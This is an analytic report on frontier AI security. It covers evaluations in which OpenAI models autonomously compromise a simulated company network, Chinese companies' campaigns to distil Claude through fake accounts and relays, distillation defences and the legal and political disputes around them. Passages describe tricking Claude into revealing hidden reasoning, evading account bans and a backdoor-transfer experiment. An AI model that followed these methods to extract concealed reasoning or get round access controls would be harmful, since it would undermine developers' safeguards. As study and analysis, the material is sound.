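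The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network had stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

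*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen on its ranges before.

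The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Zero Energy was also a simulated company network. A developer that follows RAND's higher levels keeps its weights in a separate, isolated store, so an attacker who had taken over the office network would still have to break into that store. Tests by the security company Irregular also found limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

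These limits may not last long. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Attackers also may not need an American company's permission, because anyone can download open-weight models. AISI found that these had been closing the gap with the best closed models on hacking tasks, although it could not tell whether they would match the most recent jumps.

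Less capable attackers probably gain the most from AI. A criminal group that could never have hired a team of first-rate hackers may soon be able to rent comparable skill for a few hundred dollars a run. Security built to RAND's SL3 would then face attackers with some of the skills that RAND attributed only to states. The most capable states already have the experts, so AI would probably help them mainly by letting them run more operations, since work that used to occupy a specialist team for months could become routine. The distinction between SL4 and SL5 depends on states being able to mount only a few top-priority operations, and it would become less clear if AI let them mount many more.

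Developers can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses first, and they know their systems better than an attacker does. Some of their defences also do not depend on outwitting the attacker. Copying 2 terabytes through a 10-megabit-per-second connection takes 18.5 days however good the intruder's software is, and an intruder can reach a network with no outside connection only through a person, a supplier or a device. As hacking gets easier, protecting weights will depend more on physical limits like these and on vetting people with access, both at the developer and in the government networks that hold a copy.

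## Anthropic's reports that Chinese companies copied Claude through its answers

In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of training their own models on answers from Claude, which they got mostly through fake accounts. Anthropic says they copied some of Claude's abilities, in breach of its terms and despite its refusal to sell Claude in China. It does not allege that any of them took weights or changed a Claude model. The defences around Claude's weights did not prevent the copying, because the companies used the same service as paying customers.

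### How distillation works

A company that wants its model to write better code can collect or invent thousands of programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies, along with any of the teacher's reasoning it can see. It then discards bad replies, such as programs that fail when run, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

A copying project can be small. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The project is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

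What the student can learn depends on how much of the teacher's working the company can see. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then picks one. Someone who runs the teacher on their own computers can read all of these probabilities and train the student to match them. If T(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to token w, and S(w) is the student's, the loss at each position is

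−Σ T(w) log S(w)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller, and it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the token y that the teacher picked. The loss then shrinks to a single term:

−log S(y)

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. If it answers "Canberra" and the student gives that answer only 50%, the text-only loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 when the student reaches 90%, and to zero at 100%. The student learns the right answer, but this one reply doesn't show that the teacher gave other answers some probability, or that it rated Sydney as more likely than Melbourne. Estimating these percentages would require asking the same question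 hundreds of times.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a 2015 research paper originally used "distillation" to mean training one model to match another's probabilities. Commercial services do not give outsiders the information this requires, so Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what the Chinese companies do.

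Copying answers is often only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to the same question, and training makes the kind that scores well more likely. A company has to generate those answers with its own model and chips, but it can use a stronger model to score them.

### What Anthropic reported

The first disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), appeared on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

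DeepSeek was mainly interested in reasoning. It also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censorship. Moonshot wanted help with coding, data analysis, computer vision and models that can operate a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. To switch that fast, MiniMax had probably automated most of the work, and it evidently thought a newer model's answers were worth collecting.

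The companies reached Claude through transfer stations, grey-market relays that pass requests to an American model and hide who sent them. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Across the three companies, the average account sent only about 690 prompts, which would be normal for a programmer who uses Claude every day. Anthropic says repetition revealed the copying, because variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

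Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It relied on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but all of it comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the underlying records. Shared relays also make attribution harder, because one account may carry requests from more than one company.

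Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, as Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day.

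News reports sometimes add the two disclosures together. Sixteen million plus 28.8 million is 44.8 million, but the figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The totals differ because Anthropic rounded the February figures for three of the companies down from 16.55 million to 16 million.

Both totals are now out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers and adds Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list. The last column below assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange so that readers can roughly compare the totals with the amounts of text developers train on.

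| Disclosure | Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Tokens, at 5,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | 0.75 billion |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | 17 billion |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | 65 billion |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 144 billion |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 755 billion |
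| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 115 billion |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 60.5 billion |
| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 17 billion |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 2 billion |

The two Alibaba figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them could count exchanges twice. Without the June figure, the total is about 206 million. Alibaba's daily average was about two and a half times higher in the September figures than in the June letter. Either the company increased its use of Claude after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later linked more of the traffic to it.

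The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much of Claude a company copied. Alibaba also used Claude to build the software that trains its models, and Zhipu spent most of its exchanges on cleaning up material it had already collected. But the counts leave out copying that didn't go through a company's own accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from relays and similar services. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own relay, apparently to record what passed through it. The relay offered American models and none of MiniMax's. Anthropic gave no exchange count for either company in September.

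Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, showed Claude's answers to its users, and kept at least some of those answers for training. The forwarding gave Anthropic, an American company, sensitive Chinese and Russian material. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. DeepSeek passed on material from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry, including working passwords for a government database.

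### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI had made a similar accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" and was using new methods to disguise what it was doing (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had first raised the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The origins of R1 are still in dispute. Yusuf Mahmood, in testimony to the same committee in April 2026, called it the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. Researchers at Oxford and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen write that DeepSeek's team later rebutted the allegation, which has since resurfaced (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

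Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. The report attributes the copying to companies and researchers "globally" and does not single out China, although Mahmood told the committee that Google had accused Chinese companies. Google found no direct attacks on frontier models by government-backed hacking groups during 2025.

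Google also wrote that distillation typically poses little risk to users, because it does "not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services". The developer bears the loss. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's cases, because the companies sent their prompts to the public service and did not access the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

### How much the companies gained

Whether 150,000 exchanges is a lot depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges in the February disclosure equal about 0.005% of that total, and Alibaba's 151 million equal about 5%. Neither set of answers is large enough to build a frontier model's general knowledge.

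Fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes how a model answers, needs far less material. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude are nearly a fifth of that, and MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times as many. Lambert compared the exchanges with the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which contained 20 billion tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he considered enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect and guessed that a small team was behind them. That was reasonable in February, but over two weeks in July DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges, about 80 times the earlier total.

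The volume of answers is still only a rough guide to how much a model gains from training on them. Interconnects notes many cases in which training on a strong teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem. A company that only wanted to teach its model a missing skill might get most of the benefit from a small, well-chosen set of answers.

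Experiments on smaller models give some idea of what distillation can do. Javaheri and colleagues trained models from several families on the same maths questions, using distillation, reinforcement learning or both, and tested them on three sets of maths problems. In almost every case, distillation alone did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best, but the team had the resources to test that combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

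The reason seems to be that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to solve them on the first attempt. If the same holds for much larger models, a company that is good at reinforcement learning gains the most from copying, but it still has to do the most expensive part of the later training itself. Lambert similarly doubts that distillation explains the Chinese companies' success, because their published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning, and Claude's answers cannot replace the ones their own models have to generate.

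*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained teacher models on the questions from standard tests, then trained student models on unrelated material the teachers had written. Even some students trained only on sequences of numbers scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The researchers also gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests when a trigger appeared. Students picked this up only weakly from text, and much more strongly when trained on the teacher's output probabilities. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers might therefore transfer knowledge it never asked about but miss most of a hidden behaviour.

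Anthropic worries most that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained on its answers. A company that collects useful answers gives its model few examples of refusing a dangerous request. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is. A model trained without copying is not necessarily safer, because its developer also has to decide to add safeguards.

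Sources disagree about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China has 14%. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies stay so close with so much less computing capacity. An American official told Reuters that the American government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed as much.

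The companies' behaviour suggests that copying is valuable but not essential. Alibaba probably would not have kept thousands of fake accounts running for months if the answers were useless. But in 2023 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). It remained one of China's leading AI developers.

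### Defences, and what they cost

Anthropic's main defence is to look for signs of a relay, try to identify the company behind it, and ban all the accounts together. This works only for a while. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic also asks some customers to prove who they are, which inconveniences honest people and may do little to stop a relay that uses stolen identities.

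Developers also hide their models' reasoning. On hard problems, Claude, GPT and Gemini give the customer the answer with only a summary of the reasoning. The summary is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model, but also for a customer who wants to check the model's work. Anthropic found that several companies had tricked Claude into revealing more of its reasoning. One of them tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different approach. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since restricted what new accounts can change in a conversation with its Fable models.

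Even if a developer hides a model's reasoning, summaries of it may contain most of what a student model needs. Javaheri and colleagues compared a student trained with the help of summaries and final answers with one trained on the teacher's full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two improved by similar amounts. The team also got useful training material from commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and told all three developers before publishing. A developer could leave more out of the answers, but some legitimate users need the same detail as a copier. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, needs every step.

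Another approach is to alter the teacher's output so that it reads normally but is less useful for training a student. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the teacher's choice of tokens in ways meant to harm the student. Javaheri's team tried it at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students did worse at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap. The highest strength did lasting harm to the student, mostly because the teacher had become so bad. The team thought even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

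Other tests also found problems with these defences. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student give more weight to the most useful examples, as a real copier could. Against the leading defences, this raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% compared with training on every example equally. Antidistillation sampling also made the teacher take 2.9 times as long on a set of school maths problems, while the team's own simpler method made it take 1.6 times as long. A developer would have to pay for that extra computing on honest users' requests as well. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports another side effect: a teacher defended by antidistillation sampling sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, though the question was in English.

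*DistillGuard* (2026) compares nine defences on one open-weight model and finds that none protected the model well without making it much worse for its users. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning cut its own accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. Paraphrasing its answers broke some of the code in them.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a language model to rewrite the teacher model's reasoning before a customer sees it. The rewritten text was much less useful for training a student model, and the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewriting could also leave a watermark, a statistical signature that shows up in any student trained on the text. A watermark does not prevent copying, but it could provide evidence that outsiders can check, which Anthropic's accusations lack.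 However, Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning considerably less readable.

A developer can also keep its best model away from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to everyone. Strong safeguards on a public model can help as well. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model, because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

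### Whether copying answers is theft

Distillation is lawful, and Anthropic calls only covert, industrial-scale campaigns "illicit". These typically depend on fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group goes further and calls the unauthorised copying of Gemini "effectively" a form of intellectual property theft.

Critics answer that almost everyone in the industry trains on other models' output. The ban on using a service to build a competing model is years old, and Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about breaking it until 2024. No developer took action against them. The developers also built their own models from other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used.

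Critics also question Anthropic's motive for reporting the copying. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that the copying strengthens the case for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which it already supported. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai draws attention to the connection. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a possible valuation of $1 trillion, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Publicizing the copying could hurt that sale as well as help it, since investors may be reluctant to pay that much for a company whose product others can copy cheaply.

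Anthropic replies by pointing to how the companies behaved. An academic who trains a small model on a few thousand answers does not normally use stolen credit cards, invent thousands of customers, or secretly forward other people's private documents. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone does the same thing, but not to the charge of hypocrisy over the authors' books. Even so, Anthropic's past conduct does not excuse that of the Chinese companies.

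Legally, the copying is closer to breach of contract than to theft. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and a customer who accepts those terms and then ignores them breaches the contract. Copyright is unlikely to add much, because American law protects only works with a human author and most of Claude's answers probably don't qualify.

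Whether the copying broke trade-secret law is harder to say. Claude's answers are hardly secret, since any customer can get them, but its hidden reasoning is a better candidate because Anthropic tries to conceal it. In civil cases, federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Anthropic could argue that the companies lied about who they were and used deception to get protected material from Claude. The companies could reply that they had only studied a product on sale. In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and, according to an American official, said it was open to acting where there was real theft.

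If the relays used stolen credit cards and passwords, as Anthropic says, that was theft in the ordinary sense. Its victims were the owners of the cards and accounts and anyone who had to cover the bills. A prosecutor could bring charges without showing that Claude's answers were anyone's property.

Export controls do not yet cover copying a model through its answers. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Osmonbekov, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." An API is the interface through which programs use Claude. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that was still in committee in Congress in June 2026, would extend the controls to foreigners who use sensitive American technology through the cloud in ways that could seriously endanger national security.

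## The U.S. agencies' advisory of September 2026 and the role of the Chinese state

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), repeating an accusation that American developers and the White House had made earlier in the year. It names six companies and lists the American models each is accused of copying. The accusation is of unauthorised distillation, not theft of weights.

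In the advisory, the U.S. agencies endorse the developers' reports but disclose little of the evidence, and the entry for DeepSeek contains dates that cannot be right. The public record shows that the Chinese state knows about the accusations, defends the companies and uses some of their models, but not that it ordered the six companies to copy anything.

### What each company is accused of

| Company | Period | American models listed | Abilities sought | Chinese model |
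|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude models, two Gemini previews, five GPT models, Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, answering questions, acting as an agent | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters | Qwen family |
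| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three Gemini models | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models, five GPT-5 variants | Coding, acting as an agent | Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | Not specified |

Some of the details about Z.AI come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies put the total for all six companies at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". That is much vaguer than the count in Anthropic's own reports, which is more than 200 million exchanges with Claude alone.

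The companies sent some requests directly to developers' APIs and others through cloud providers that resell American models. They also used aggregators, which offer many developers' models over one connection and automatically remove information about the user. Transfer stations let them get around the ban on customers in China. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. Because a subscription has a fixed monthly fee, a team that uses it all day pays little per answer. StepFun ran pools of employee accounts and spread the work evenly among them, according to SecureWorld.

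If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers to detect whether a developer had started to degrade them. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and gave it instructions meant to pass it off as a MiniMax product.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek copied 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but this is impossible given the developers' release dates.

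| Date | American models on DeepSeek's list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | | V3 (26 December), R1 (20 January) |
| February to April 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Updated V3 (24 March) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) | Updated R1 (28 May) |
| July and August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) | V3.1 (21 August) |
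| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | V3.2-Exp (29 September) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 (1 December) |

The table leaves out the entries "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

At least eight of the 12 models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original R1. DeepSeek could have used some of them for later versions, such as Claude 3.7 for the R1 update in May and GPT-5 for one of the V3 versions that followed in the autumn. But the release dates still conflict with the stated period. Four of the listed models came out after June 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out a month too late even if "mid-2025" includes all of August. Most likely, someone merged findings from a longer campaign and put the wrong end date on them.

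This matters most for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous and was, according to the advisory, "released in early 2025". Of the models on the list, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4o for R1. None of these was built for long reasoning, R1's speciality. OpenAI's o1 was built for it and had been available since September 2024, but it is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have copied o1 or other models for R1, but the advisory's list is weak evidence of that.

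The other entries are more plausible. All the models on StepFun's list were available during the stated period. MiniMax's list includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released three weeks after MiniMax released M2, but an updated M2 followed in December 2025 and could explain why Gemini 3 Pro is listed.

Moonshot's list has smaller oddities. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 different models, but "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is also listed. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a licence that lets anyone build on them. Training on that model's answers hardly counts as extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities", which is how the agencies describe the companies' activity.

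### How much the agencies prove

The agencies describe the methods in detail, but readers cannot check how the agencies linked particular accounts to particular companies. The links may rest on intercepted messages or human sources that the agencies cannot reveal. The advisory also repeats some material that developers had already published, such as the report that MiniMax quickly switched to a new Claude model. It is therefore only partly independent confirmation of the developers' claims, though the agencies presumably examined those claims before endorsing them.

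According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and had used relays to get round OpenAI's access restrictions. Two competing developers that each examined their own traffic have therefore reported similar behaviour by DeepSeek.

The claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, and "not merely a supplement", is much harder to support. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these show only that the companies badly wanted the answers. Copied answers are a small share of a model's training data, though they matter more in fine-tuning, where the model may learn the ability that customers pay for. To establish that distillation is the core of the strategy, the agencies would need internal company records or a comparison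 of the same model trained with and without American answers.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" acquired through distillation. The figure is incomplete, since DeepSeek based it on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour and noted in its technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But the answers used for distillation may not have cost much. Ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000 at GPT-4o's list price in late 2024 of $10 per million output tokens, or about 2% of the published figure. The agencies probably mean the value of the American research that went into the answers, which is much larger but does not belong in DeepSeek's accounts.

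### The three recommended actions

The agencies advise American developers to get better at detecting copying, alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other and with cloud companies.

To detect copying, developers can look for accounts that use far more than a typical subscriber or reach their limit as soon as they are opened. They can also compare registration and payment details across accounts. Sharing intelligence makes sense because a copier who spreads requests across four developers and several cloud companies may look ordinary to each of them. However, SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who should bring these competitors together or what legal protection they would have.

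Altering answers is the most contentious of the three. A developer could give a suspected copier shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. It would have to do this secretly, because a copier who learned of the change would switch accounts. But experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that subtle changes do little lasting harm to a student model that later goes through reinforcement learning.

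Honest customers could also receive worse answers without knowing why. A defence contractor that tests a public service's reliability by sending it thousands of variations of one prompt would look a lot like someone trying to copy the model. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a developer first has to recognise which users they are. Changes to the public service would not affect the Pentagon's own copy of Claude.

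### How far the Chinese state is involved

The advisory's summary reads "Likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies are following that convention, they leave a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence of state direction.

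A government may know that its companies are copying foreign models, tolerate it, order it or benefit from it. The evidence for each is different.

The claim that the Chinese state was aware of the activity is the easiest to support, at least for 2026. Chinese officials have publicly answered the accusations since April and have heard them privately from American officials. Public evidence does not settle whether they knew of DeepSeek's activity in late 2024.

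There is also good evidence that the Chinese state tolerates distillation. China's Commerce Ministry defends it as normal practice and objects to the geographic restrictions that the companies are accused of evading. However, its officials indicated in July that they were open to acting on real theft, and Beijing has not openly endorsed the use of fake accounts or stolen credit cards.

CyberScoop goes further and reports that Beijing's leaders have "tacitly encouraged" the copying but not directed it. The best evidence of encouragement is indirect. A joint report on Chinese AI models, published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, describes how state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses. China's cabinet, the State Council, has also called for an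 open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". These policies reward companies for publishing strong, cheap models, which gives a company with too few chips to build one unaided a reason to take shortcuts. However, the subsidies do not show that the state told companies to copy Claude.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese state directed the six companies' campaigns, but parts of its military have copied American models themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a Reuters finding that Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which it calls the army's main cyberwarfare group, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The unit used GPT-3.5's answers to develop a small model for handling sensitive data on military networks. The unit is part of the government, so there is no need to prove that the government ordered the copying. However, GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the project seems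 tiny compared with the companies' campaigns.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and gives examples beyond Unit 96941. Some of the researchers who worked on copying foreign models had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or state-owned research academies, and some papers described ways to hide evidence of copying. Developers were also building distilled models for surveillance, policing and cyber operations.

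The Chinese state clearly benefits from some of the companies' models. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and for Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The Washington research organisation CNAS (2026) reports that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

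But the Chinese state's use of a model is weak evidence of who planned the copying. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a Chinese army unit can download one without a special relationship with the company. American companies download them too, and the House committees questioned Airbnb and DoorDash as part of their inquiry. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so Beijing could demand a company's help or its data. That power is a good reason for an American agency to avoid Chinese models, but it is not evidence that Beijing had Claude copied.

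It is also unclear how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. According to SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", since the scores don't show how much of a model's ability comes from Chinese engineering and how much was copied.

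The timing is another reason for caution, because distillation alone does not explain when the gap narrowed and widened. Most of the narrowing took place before or just after late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the gap widened during 2025 while several campaigns were under way. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without the later copying. A later comparison shows a smaller gap again, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163.

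### China's replies

Beijing first responded on 27 July 2026 to American officials' accusations that Moonshot had used American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. It added that some Chinese models already lead the world.

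The first argument has some merit, because a company cannot build a model's general knowledge from a rival's answers in a few weeks. But it can fine-tune a nearly finished model in that time, especially if its software starts collecting answers the day a new American model appears, as MiniMax's evidently did.

The ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. It also complained of double standards, saying that American companies train on the output of Chinese models. But Chinese developers publish many of those models for others to use, while Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China. The ministry did not address the fake accounts in its reply.

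The ministry also said that China "will resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation. It did not specify any countermeasures, and in the same statement it offered to discuss AI with Washington on equal terms.

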